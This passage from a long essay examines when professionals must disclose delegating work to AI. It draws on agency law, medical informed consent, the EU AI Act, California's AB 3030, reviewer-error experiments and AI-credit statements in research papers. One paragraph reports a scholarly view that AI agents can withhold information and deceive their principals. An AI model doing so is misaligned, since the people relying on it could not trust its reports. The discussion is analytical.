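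Several states have rejected the exception for close supervision. The D.C. Bar names Kentucky's supreme court and the bar associations of Illinois, New York and Ohio. The New Hampshire Bar Association's *Ethics Committee Formal Opinion #1995/96‑3* (1995) also requires full disclosure when a firm uses temporary lawyers on a client's case. Illinois is not entirely consistent. Under another opinion summarised by the Illinois State Bar Association, paying a closely supervised temporary lawyer by the hour does not require disclosure. For outsourced work, Illinois ordinarily expects informed consent, and always requires it when a lawyer hands over substantial responsibility for a matter. The stricter approach spares the firm from judging the quality of its own supervision.

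### Human subagents

A lawyer is the client's agent, so general agency law also applies. An agent's authority to appoint a subagent can be implicit. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an agent has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to do it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant told to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. Sending it by the most expensive courier is probably within the assistant's authority, because the instruction stressed speed and left the method open.

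The same test applies to appointing a subagent. A client who hires a large law firm presumably expects a partner to give research to a junior colleague, but a client who hires a well-known negotiator may not expect someone else to come to the meeting instead. Some acts cannot be delegated, and if an agent performs one, it does not count as the principal having performed it.

The appointing agent remains responsible for the subagent's conduct. Under the *Restatement*, the subagent is also the principal's agent, and so must be loyal to the principal and protect the principal's confidential information, even if the two have never met.

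Under the *Restatement*, as *Governing AI Agents* explains, an agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the principal would want to know or that are material to the agent's duties. The *Restatement* has no separate rule requiring notice whenever work is passed on, but this duty would cover the use of a subagent whom the principal would want to know about. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), in dealings with outsiders, the law also generally treats a principal as knowing what the agent knows about the work. A principal could therefore be harmed if a subagent learned something important and never reported it.

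### What carries over to AI

Five facts recur in these rules: whether the client or patient chose a particular person, whether the delegate exercises judgment, how closely the chosen professional supervises, whether confidential information leaves that professional's control, and whether the arrangement affects the price. If the parties agreed that a particular person would do the work, a change may have to be disclosed even when the substitute is closely supervised, as in Belin's case. Sharing confidential information with outsiders requires consent no matter how good their work is. Price matters least, because firms can often keep their margins private if the total fee is reasonable.

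The manufacturer's lawyer from the opening example would have trouble with most of these. The lawyer let the AI agent judge which terms were risky, then checked a memo without reading the whole agreement. That is much looser supervision than a surgeon agreeing to each cut. If the AI runs on a vendor's computers, the firm has also sent the client's prices to an outside company. The ABA's reasoning about outsourcing applies here with little change, since it covers computer services as well as people. Formal Opinion 512, the ABA's 2024 opinion on AI, draws on the same duties. If the client chose this lawyer for their experience with supply contracts, a competent review by software may still be less than the client paid for.

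But when software reads a contract, nobody touches the client's body, so the client cannot sue for battery, the claim that protected Perna regardless of the outcome. The client would have to allege a breach of their agreement or of professional duty, and might have no loss to recover if the memo was sound.

AI also lacks the licence and legal duties that make delegating to people safer. A temporary lawyer has a licence to lose and must keep the client's secrets, and a subagent can be sued. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* points out that software cannot consent to an agency relationship or worry about penalties. Treating AI as a tool that clients need not hear about makes sense for software that corrects spelling, but is much less convincing when the software decides which clauses the lawyer will look at. The ABA excused firms from disclosing temporary lawyers partly because it assumed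 the firms could discipline them. With AI, the client has only the lawyer's checking to rely on, so the case for the same exception is weaker.

Naming the delegate is also less informative when the delegate is an AI. A patient who knows a surgeon's name can look up the surgeon's training. But *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that what looks like a single AI agent is often several copies running on different models, so the product's name may reveal little about which model read a contract's liability clauses. A firm can instead test the system on contracts its lawyers have already reviewed and tell the client the results, which are more useful than the name.

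Legal scholars disagree about whether AI would be better than people at reporting to a principal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* argues that developers can require software to pass on information and leave it little room to do otherwise, whereas a human agent can easily stay silent. *Governing AI Agents* counters that AI systems can withhold information and deceive, and that researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a system "knows". The first argument is stronger for records that the surrounding software makes automatically, such as which pages the agent opened, and the second for the agent's own explanation of why it considered a clause safe. The manufacturer's lawyer could use the records to tell the client which pages the AI had opened, but would have to read the clause to vouch for the advice.

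## Whether a doctor's use of AI is material to the patient

A doctor who uses AI to read a scan or choose a drug still explains the result in person, so the patient may never learn that software shaped the advice. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively concluded that this silence would not usually breach US informed consent law. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argued that doctors have no ethical duty to disclose their use of AI either, against what he took to be the usual view among ethicists. Frank Ursin and colleagues, for example, had written that failing to tell patients "may amount to a form of deceit".

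Hatherley limits his argument to software that advises a doctor. He leaves out surgical robots, and systems that keep learning after a hospital has installed them.

### A doctor's other sources

Cohen compares AI advice with the other sources a doctor may draw on for a recommendation, such as vague memories of a lecture, what colleagues did during training, recent journal articles and the results of the last thirty patients. The law does not require doctors to list these sources, and most patients would find it odd if one did. If AI is one more source of this kind, a court is unlikely to treat it differently.

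One difference is that nobody may be able to explain how an AI system reached its answer. Cohen imagines a doctor who consults an astrologer, which any reasonable patient would want to know. He thinks this is objectionable because the doctor has no good reason to believe astrology works. Doctors can recommend aspirin without knowing how it works, and they rely on a regulator's approval to prescribe drugs whose trials they have never read. By the same reasoning, a doctor would have to disclose using AI only if there was no good evidence that it improved decisions, such as a clinical trial or a regulator's review.

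Comparing AI to a doctor's memory or journals is much less persuasive when the AI forms the judgment. Cohen concedes this with the example of a patient who goes to a famous diagnostician and unknowingly gets a junior colleague's diagnosis. He thinks some courts might allow a claim. The more automatically a doctor adopts the AI's recommendation, the more the AI resembles that colleague. Patients also expect a doctor to draw on memory and journals, so they aren't misled when the doctor doesn't mention them, but they may not expect the doctor to pass on a conclusion that software reached.

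Hatherley would reply that a doctor who gives software such a large role is misusing it. He thinks the hospital should stop the practice, and worries that hospitals and developers could use disclosure to avoid blame for harm. That risk is a good reason not to accept disclosure as a substitute for safe practice. But a patient whose doctor already relies too heavily on the software would still benefit from knowing, because they could ask for a second opinion.

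Cohen finds the ethical case for disclosure strongest when a hospital policy or an insurer's payment rule restricts the doctor's freedom to disregard the AI, or when the doctor lacks good grounds for believing that the AI is right. An ordinary journal article doesn't restrict a doctor in that way, so the comparison between AI and other sources fails in the first situation even if the software is accurate.

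### Risk, refusal and autonomy

Hatherley identifies four arguments for disclosure, based on risk, rights, autonomy and materiality. The argument from risk is that AI exposes patients to dangers they should be able to decline. Someone could alter a scan to fool the software, a system may perform worse in a new hospital, and many systems have worked better for white patients than for others. Hatherley replies that attackers are more likely to want insurance money than to want to hurt patients. He also notes that nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, which has shut down operating theatres. He thinks hospitals should restrict unreliable software or not use it. He considers it a double standard to require doctors to disclose the software's biases but not their own.

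His reply about attackers is convincing, but his reply about bias is weaker. Doctors can rarely measure their own biases, whereas a hospital can test how often its software is wrong for different groups of patients. A hospital that has those figures can tell the patient something specific.

Hospitals also do not always test software well before using it. For *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ulizio, Dua and colleagues held focus groups with 19 people at the Texas Medical Center in Houston, including doctors, developers and two patient advocates. Participants described a sepsis alert that performed poorly across diverse groups of patients. One doctor said that "everybody hates the sepsis alerts" and that staff had learned what to click to get past them.

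The argument from rights comes from Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who in 2020 proposed a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Patients cannot use this right if they don't know that AI is involved. A weak version covers only decisions that AI makes alone, while a strong version extends to any AI involvement. Hatherley points out that the argument for disclosure needs the strong version, because a doctor always takes part in the decision when software only gives advice. Ploug and Holm base the right on a more general right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as a concern that AI diagnosis will fall under the control of a monopoly.

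Hatherley thinks this right is far too broad. Patients have long had rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers limit treatment to control costs, but they have no right to opt out of it. As manufacturers build AI into X-ray and MRI machines, a hospital might also have to keep a second set of equipment for patients who object. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024) reports that EU patients' rights do not explicitly include a right to refuse automated medical decisions.

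A narrower right to refuse AI is easier to defend. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of patients who object to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Some want to keep their records away from an outside company, while others want the hospital to provide a separate service without AI. They think the first group has a stronger claim, since a separate service requires staff and money that other patients also need. Both groups would have to know about the AI before they could make their requests. A right to refuse some uses of AI can therefore support disclosure even if the hospital does not have to offer an alternative to every use.

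The argument from autonomy is that AI can impose values the patient does not share. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, prioritised cancer treatments likely to extend a patient's life over those likely to preserve its quality, and some patients would choose the opposite. Others add that a doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to explain why the patient received one diagnosis rather than another.

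Hatherley answers that textbooks contain values too, and that doctors can still discuss the options with the patient. He also points out that disclosing the use of an opaque system does not make its reasoning clearer. He is right that merely mentioning AI would achieve little here. A patient choosing a cancer treatment needs to know that the ranking favours survival, and a doctor could explain that without mentioning AI.

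### Whether a preference makes a fact material

Hatherley attributes the argument from materiality to Findley, Woods and colleagues' *Keeping the Patient at the Center of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2020). By his account, they hold that a fact is likely to be material if disclosing it would lead a substantial number of patients to change their decisions. They expect the use of AI to be material by this standard because many people have strong feelings about it. People also tend to avoid algorithms even when the algorithms perform better than humans, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

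Hatherley objects that this would make doctors disclose anything patients were prejudiced against. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but that would not oblige the doctor to tell them. This shows that the number of patients who would change their minds cannot settle what must be disclosed, but it does not make their preferences irrelevant. The use of AI may greatly affect how a doctor reaches a diagnosis, whereas the doctor's sexuality does not.

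He also argues that a reasonable patient would not be put off by AI, because algorithm aversion is irrational. It is irrational to reject a system that one has good reason to think is more accurate, but a patient may not have that reason. A system's average accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate it will be for someone whose group was barely represented in the training data. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026) warns that systems can perform worse for children, people with a high body mass index and people with darker skin when developers train them on too few such patients. Temsah and colleagues conclude that refusal can be a rational response to this uncertainty. *Race in the Machine* argues that racial injustice might look like a country where, under law and ethics, people of colour need not be told about medical AI that probably encodes centuries of unequal care.

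Some objections are harder to count as reasonable. Cohen imagines a cancer patient who distrusts all AI because their brother died in an assembly-line accident involving it. The distrust is understandable, but the accident has no bearing on how well software chooses cancer treatments. In Britain, a doctor must also consider what matters to the particular patient, but this requirement may not cover such a case. Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, notes that the British test concerns the risks of treatment, and doubts that disliking AI makes a treatment any riskier.

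*Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (2023) explains that British patients may decline treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, though they may be unable to stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their samples. The right to refuse is broader than the right to information, so a doctor does not have to volunteer every fact that might lead a patient to refuse. But if the patient asks, the doctor should answer honestly. Cohen thinks that falsely denying the use of AI could be grounds for an informed consent claim, even where silence would not be.

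### What patients say

Cohen suggested an experiment to find out what patients consider material. Researchers would describe a recommendation to two groups, mention AI to only one of them, and compare how many people accepted it. He guessed that patients would care a lot if the decision was important and the AI had largely made it.

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, which measured satisfaction instead of decisions. In late 2023, 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee read replies to invented messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, wrote the others. The researchers attributed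 each reply at random to a doctor, to AI or to nobody, so some attributions were false.

Participants preferred the AI's replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed. They rated them 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. But telling participants that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with telling them a doctor had, whoever the real author was. They were satisfied with 78% of the replies attributed to AI and 82% of those attributed to a doctor. The researchers found no significant evidence that the effect depended on how serious the topic was. This doesn't fit Cohen's guess, although the study may have had too few participants to detect a difference.

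The replies with no stated author scored about as well as those attributed to a doctor. The researchers suggest that people assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, a patient who isn't told that AI drafted a message may well believe that a person did.

In 2024, Hatherley knew of no evidence that people's aversion to algorithms extended to the people who use them. The Duke results suggest some aversion of this kind, but the effect was small. Participants also did not have to accept or refuse treatment, so the study cannot show that disclosure would change patients' decisions.

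Other studies have asked patients directly whether they want to be told about the use of AI. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), 28 of 42 participants said it was important or very important that their care team tell them about every use of AI. But some patients in the focus groups wanted to know about AI in surgery, diagnosis and monitoring, and were content not to be told about its use in appointment scheduling. One explained that they would know whom to contact if something went wrong.

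In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 patients at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium, and described to them a hypothetical AI tool that would help decide whether a man needed a biopsy. About 71% agreed that AI could improve the diagnosis of prostate cancer, but only 45% would want such a tool for themselves, while another 45% were unsure and 10% said no. Among the 28 who were unsure or unwilling, the most common serious concern was losing human connection, ahead of inaccurate diagnosis.

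The researchers also held interviews and focus groups with 16 patients, who disagreed about disclosure. One compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools he would not ask about, and said "he doesn't need to tell me". Another, who mainly wanted to understand the advice, wanted to know that the doctor's opinion "has also been influenced by artificial intelligence". A third thought that patients should be able to decide about an intervention depending on whether AI was involved, so for that patient the information could affect the decision.

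Doctors also disagree about whether to tell patients. In *From resistance to reliance* (2026), 10 of 18 radiologists said patients should be informed and able to consent, while five saw no need for disclosure if a radiologist reviewed the results. In Houston, patient advocates and ethicists tended to favour telling patients, while doctors worried about overwhelming them. A bioinformatician asked Ulizio and colleagues whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. The comparison is fair for a tool that only carries out the surgeon's decision, but less fair for one that recommends whether to operate.

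These samples are small, except for Duke's, and the volunteers may have been unusually interested in AI. The results suggest that many patients want to know about AI in diagnosis, but provide little evidence of how many would decide differently. Patients who sue need evidence that they would have decided differently, but a fact can be material without changing the decision. Findley's test, as Hatherley describes it, is therefore stricter than the courts' test, and refuting it does not show that AI use is immaterial.

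### When the AI only takes notes

Many doctors now use AI tools that record a consultation, transcribe it and draft a note for the patient's file. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*, doubt that US informed consent law requires doctors to disclose this. The tools they discuss play no part in treatment decisions, and transcribing a conversation is not itself a medical procedure. But federal and state wiretapping laws can require consent to a recording. In one case, patients had agreed to let a chiropractor record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the Federal Wiretap Act.

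The paper describes an invented patient who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some new symptoms. The patient does not want this recorded and declines consent on a form that promises refusal will not affect care. At the appointment, the medical assistant says that most patients agree. The doctor says they rely on the recording tool and asks whether the patient has a specific concern. The patient gives in and never asks about the drugs.

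A note-taking tool can affect treatment without recommending anything, because it can change what the patient is willing to say. Gerke and Simon warn that these tools sometimes invent content and may misunderstand strong accents, and another doctor could later rely on the faulty note. But a doctor who isn't typing can pay more attention to the patient, which may improve care.

If the doctor had recorded this patient secretly, the patient would probably have asked the question and might have received better treatment. The doctor should still disclose the recording, because patients should control whether a record of their drug use exists. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether AI's role is material to a treatment decision from whether a hospital may lawfully process the patient's data. A note-taking tool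 may raise only the second issue, but patients still need to know about it before they start talking.

The patient in this example knew about the tool and had already refused it, so disclosure was not enough protection without a doctor who was willing to switch it off. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (2026) recommends that clinicians disclose material uses of note-taking tools, and obtain consent where the law or the context requires it. Psychotherapy is an obvious context for asking for consent, since treatment depends on patients saying things they would not want anyone else to hear.

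### When patients come to expect AI

If everyone knew that doctors used AI, telling patients might seem pointless. Doctors already do not have to mention dangers that most people know about. The Duke researchers expect patients to get used to AI-written messages, and think the stated author may then affect their satisfaction less.

Many patients do not seem to know that AI is used in diagnosis. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (2026) surveyed 313 patients of a safety-net health system, which serves people regardless of their ability to pay. Of these, 84% were familiar with commercial uses of AI, but only 43% had heard of its use in diagnosing disease. Only 5% of those invited replied, so the true figures could be quite different. In Liège, 12 of 51 patients did not know whether AI had been used in their own diagnosis.

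Cohen points out that the argument is partly circular. Whether patients care about AI depends on how common it is and how much they know about it, which depends partly on whether doctors have to tell them. Disclosure could become unnecessary once patients expect doctors to use AI, but patients will take longer to expect it if doctors don't tell them. Expectations may also come to differ between countries, since Italy already requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

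Even well-informed patients would know only that doctors often use AI, not whether it had helped with their own diagnosis or whether anyone had tested it on people like them. Similarly, Deborah Belin knew that residents often operated at her Baltimore hospital, but she still cared who would do the cutting in her own operation. As AI becomes common, patients will learn less from a general notice that a clinic uses it. It would still be valuable for them to know about an unusual use, such as software whose advice the doctor cannot override.

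Patients may also lose the option of care without AI. In 2020, Cohen doubted that every reasonable doctor would rely on it in the foreseeable future. By 2026, most US physicians in the American Medical Association's survey used AI in some way, though far fewer used it to help with diagnosis. Cohen saw no reason to preserve older methods for patients who prefer them if AI produces better results across the board. Pruski thinks Britain's National Health Service may be unable to guarantee care without AI, just as it does not offer manual versions of processes it has automated.

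A Houston doctor who spoke to Ulizio and colleagues could not see how to switch off some of the AI models in their hospital's systems, and wondered whether a patient who objected would have to go without their care. Some participants in the study suggested telling patients about AI without letting them opt out. Disclosure would then be less useful to patients who want to avoid AI altogether, but others could still act on it. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* notes that patients who know AI contributed to their scan are better able to ask informed questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that might otherwise go unnoticed.

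## How much the AI did and whether human review is enough

AI use ranges from correcting a comma to writing a whole letter, so lawmakers and publishers have tried to separate assistance from delegation with two kinds of threshold. One depends on how much the AI did, and the other on whether a suitable person checked the result, even if the AI wrote every word.

### Thresholds based on the AI's share

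Scientific journals commonly exempt light editing. Springer Nature, a large journal publisher, does not require authors to declare "AI assisted copy editing", which it defines as improving the readability, style, grammar and tone of text that a person wrote. The exemption does not cover "generative editorial work and autonomous content creation". So an author who uses a chatbot to polish every sentence of a paper doesn't have to disclose it, but one who has it write the discussion section does.

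Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it, but exempts standard editing. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), editing stops being standard when it affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". Correcting grammar or translating a text does not require a mark, but summarising it does, as does a paraphrase that changes its style, structure and meaning.

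Both definitions are easy to apply to a corrected comma or an invented paragraph, but harder to apply to an edit that turns "may cause" into "causes". A copy-editing tool could make that change to improve readability, but in a medical paper it would change the finding. The author can only know that the editing was light by comparing the two versions, so even this kind of threshold depends on someone checking.

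The US Copyright Office considers how much the AI did because copyright protects only what a human author created. Since 2023, it has required applicants to disclose AI-generated content that is "more than de minimis" (more than trivial) and to exclude it from their claim. That year, it limited the registration of Kris Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* to the text and the selection and arrangement of the images, because Kashtanova had made the images with Midjourney, an image generator.

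Human review doesn't help a copyright applicant, because reading and approving an AI-written article doesn't make someone its author. A European newspaper could therefore publish the reviewed article without labeling it for readers, but would still have to declare the AI's part when registering it with the US Copyright Office.

### Thresholds based on human review

The newspaper would need no label because of an exception in Article 50(4) of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to disclose their use of AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The exception applies regardless of how much of the text the AI wrote, provided the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and someone holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it.

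The European Commission interprets review strictly. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and professional judgement, deliberately examine the substance of the text, and at least check the facts. An editor exercising control must be able to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and the mere existence of an editorial policy do not count. In one of the examples that fails, a second AI system reviews and edits AI-written articles before a human editor checks the grammar. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who is editorially responsible and how to contact them.

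These guidelines do not bind courts. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready, and they apply only once adopted. Most professional advice also falls outside Article 50(4), because a text counts as published only if a fairly large and indeterminate number of people could read it. AI-altered advice from a consultant to a client is one example of what the rule excludes. The manufacturer's lawyer could therefore skim the memo without breaching the rule, though the manufacturer depends on that memo more than most readers depend on any one article.

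Individual messages fall under Article 50(1), which requires telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission considers that AI-generated replies require disclosure unless they "have been properly reviewed and sent by humans", who must also be the customer's main point of contact. It is not enough that a person could step in. A chatbot therefore triggers the duty even if a supervisor is watching, but a customer service worker who gets help from AI with an email does not.

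California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, has a similar exemption for healthcare. If a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's health, the message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if the message was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills.

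AB 3030 does not specify how thorough the reading has to be. A doctor who glances at a draft and clicks "send" has arguably read and reviewed it under the law, but a glance would not count as review under the Brussels guidelines. The patient gets no notice in either case, and the Duke experiment suggests that people who receive an unlabelled reply tend to assume a person wrote it.

### Which uses people think need disclosure

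Two studies from 2026 asked people when AI use should be disclosed. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026), 109 computer science researchers rated 21 research tasks from 1 (authors need not disclose AI use) to 5 (authors must always disclose it). They rated each task three times: with no mention of human involvement, with the author leading and closely checking the AI, and with the AI leading under loose supervision.

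| Use of AI | Mean rating |
| --- | --- |
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 |
| Proposing new hypotheses | 3.54 |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 |
| Cleaning and reformatting data | 3.24 |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 |
| Finding relevant literature | 2.46 |

Editing a paper for readability also scored below 2.5, so the respondents broadly agree with journals that exempt copy-editing. They disagree with the European Commission, which exempts translation from marking. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that AI translation can introduce subtle errors, but also warn that disclosing it may reveal that the authors are not native English speakers and expose them to prejudice from reviewers.

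Supervision also affected the ratings, which rose by an average of 0.49 points when the AI led and fell by 0.44 when the author did. The paper suggests making disclosure mandatory for tasks rated above 3.5, recommending it between 2.5 and 3.5, and leaving it optional below that. A drop of 0.44 would still leave synthetic data at about 3.6, within the mandatory range. The exact cut-offs deserve less confidence than the order of the tasks, because individual researchers disagreed a great deal and the respondents had probably thought about disclosure more than most.

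The second study looked at writing by people in general. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave each of 727 US participants one imaginary situation, such as reading a job applicant's cover letter or writing a tutorial, and asked whether disclosing the use of AI was necessary. The descriptions varied in four ways:

- whether the writer could have produced comparable work without AI, which the study calls replaceability
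- how much effort the writer put in
- whether the writer steered the AI towards a definite plan or let it take the lead
- whether the writer used the output almost unchanged or only as a reference

Three of the four factors made a difference. The study measured their effects in odds, the number of people who thought disclosure necessary divided by the number who did not. Among readers, using the output almost unchanged multiplied the odds by about 2.6. The odds fell by about half if the writer could have managed without AI, and by about 70% if the writer had steered it. Effort had no significant effect, which surprised the researchers because people often value work by how hard it was to make. Whether the text was meant to inform, to entertain or to help someone judge the writer had no significant effect either. But none of the examples the researchers give involved paid advice, and a client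 who pays by the hour may well care about effort.

Participants who imagined themselves as the writer saw less need for disclosure than those who imagined themselves as the reader. The gap was large when the writer had let the AI lead. With the other three factors also at their low settings, the writers' odds of seeing a need for disclosure were about 80% lower than the readers'. The study's estimates imply almost no gap when the writer had steered the AI, because steering made readers less concerned about disclosure and writers slightly more concerned. Fang and colleagues suggest that people tend to credit themselves with a good result, and that writers may stop noticing AI once it is part of their ordinary software.

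This complicates any rule that relies on the writer's judgment of what matters, because the writers who hand the most control to AI seem to be the ones whose judgment differs most from their readers'. The study does not establish that any of these uses is legally material, since participants were reacting to imaginary cases and thinking disclosure necessary is not the same as acting on it. But it is a reason to base a rule on facts that others could verify, such as whether the writer used the AI's text unchanged.

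### How many errors get past a reviewer

Exempting reviewed work makes sense if review makes AI output about as reliable as a person's own work. Whether it does depends on how often the AI is wrong and how many of its errors the reviewer fails to catch:

**remaining error rate = AI's error rate × share of its errors that the reviewer misses**

Suppose a clinic's AI drafts 1,000 replies to patients and gets 10% of them wrong. A careful doctor who reviews the drafts misses 20% of the errors, and a hurried one misses 70%. Doctors who write their own replies get 4% wrong. These numbers are invented.

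| Who produces the reply | Calculation | Wrong replies per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, no review | 10% × 100% | 100 |
| AI, cursory review | 10% × 70% | 70 |
| AI, careful review | 10% × 20% | 20 |
| Doctor without AI | 4% | 40 |

Careful review leaves half as many errors as a doctor working alone, while cursory review leaves nearly twice as many. The AI's error rate is 10% and the doctor's is 4%, so the two methods produce equal numbers of errors when the reviewer misses 40% of the AI's errors. Under AB 3030, the clinic could probably send the replies without a notice whether the review was careful or cursory.

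If a better AI got only 3% of replies wrong, even its unchecked drafts would be more accurate than the doctors' own replies, and a patient who cared only about accuracy would have more reason to worry about a doctor who refused to use it. But reviewers who rarely find mistakes may stop looking for them. If the careful doctor started to miss 60% of errors instead of 20%, nearly all of the AI's improvement would be lost, with 18 wrong replies per 1,000 compared with 20 before.

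The formula leaves out mistakes that the reviewer adds. If the careful doctor introduced errors into 1% of the 900 correct drafts in the first example, there would be nine more wrong replies, or 29 in all. The formula also counts a wrong opening time the same as a wrong dose, so a clinic that relied on it would have to do a separate calculation for dangerous errors.

### What experiments on reviewers have found

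Several experiments have measured how well professionals catch AI errors, usually by planting some. The one closest to the situation AB 3030 covers is *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025). Twenty primary care doctors answered simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one dealt with all four. The doctors sent at least a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

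With the hypothetical 10% error rate, missing two-thirds of the errors would leave about 67 wrong replies per 1,000, close to the figure for cursory review. Doctors could miss more or fewer errors in practice. They may take more care with real patients, but they also have less time, and errors may be rarer than in an experiment, which makes them easier to overlook. Even so, the doctors in the experiment were licensed and were doing the kind of review the Californian exemption relies on, and they missed most of the errors.

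Training does not seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other half.

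Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even very experienced reviewers miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were both correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were correct about 20% of the time and the very experienced ones about 45%. The radiologists saw the suggestion while forming their own view, as a doctor does with a drafted reply. Someone who reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer might be less influenced by it.

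These experiments show that a reviewer's licence is poor evidence of what the review will catch, though they don't show that review is useless. An organisation can measure what its reviewers catch by adding known errors to their work and counting how many they correct. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. A clinic that had tested its reviewers this way could justify relying on them far better than one that only recorded that a doctor had clicked "approve".

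### What review cannot catch

An AI that reads a contract can also leave something out, and an omission, unlike a planted error, isn't visible in the AI's text. Suppose the manufacturer's supply agreement contains 20 risky terms, and the agent describes 16 correctly, misdescribes two and overlooks two. A lawyer who compares every item in the agent's memo with its clause will catch both wrong descriptions. But however careful the lawyer is, they will miss both omissions unless they also read the rest of the agreement.

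The same problem affects journalism. An editor can verify every fact in an AI-written summary of a council meeting and still not learn that the council also voted to close a school. Fact-checking, the minimum that the European Commission expects of a reviewer, would not reveal the omission. The editor would have to read the minutes or ask someone who was there.

Even perfect human review would answer only the risk-based argument for disclosure. It would not retrieve prices already sent to the AI's vendor, or give Deborah Belin the surgeon she said she had asked for.

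### Statements that separate the AI's work from the author's

If a disclosure states who did what, no one has to decide whether the work counts as assisted or delegated. Some of the clearest examples come from theoretical computer science, where AI now produces major results. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one without making random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. This solved a problem that had been open for decades.

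The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes how the three described their part in it. They said the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and named the model, 6.2 Astra, and the effort settings they used. They said they had carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. "Written with AI assistance" would have been true of this paper too, but it would have misled readers about where the algorithm came from.

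Other papers posted that month, on related problems, describe different divisions of labour. *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026) used four AI models, only for help with the writing. In *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 discovered a first version of the algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard even to approximate. The authors simplified both, replaced one component and wrote the manuscript, and another model proofread it. A yes-or-no declaration of AI use would put these two papers and the spanning-tree paper in the same category.

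Credit is harder to divide when the ideas came out of a conversation. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* reports in its AI statement (2026) that the ideas behind two theorems were developed "through discussions with" ChatGPT-6 Astra. That may be as exact as an honest account could be, but a reader cannot tell from it who had the decisive idea.

*Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) avoids this by describing the work in chronological order. Before using AI, its author had a proof for one special kind of network. GPT-6 Astra extended the proof to networks in general and devised another result along the way. A second algorithm began with a colleague's remark, which the author asked the AI to follow up. An account like this is easier to write from notes or saved conversations than from memory.

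The same author had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the work into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and had GPT-6 Astra review the code after each session. Lean's check deserves more credit than one AI system's opinion of another's article, because a faulty step has almost no chance of passing, no matter how long the proof is or how confident it sounds. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper.

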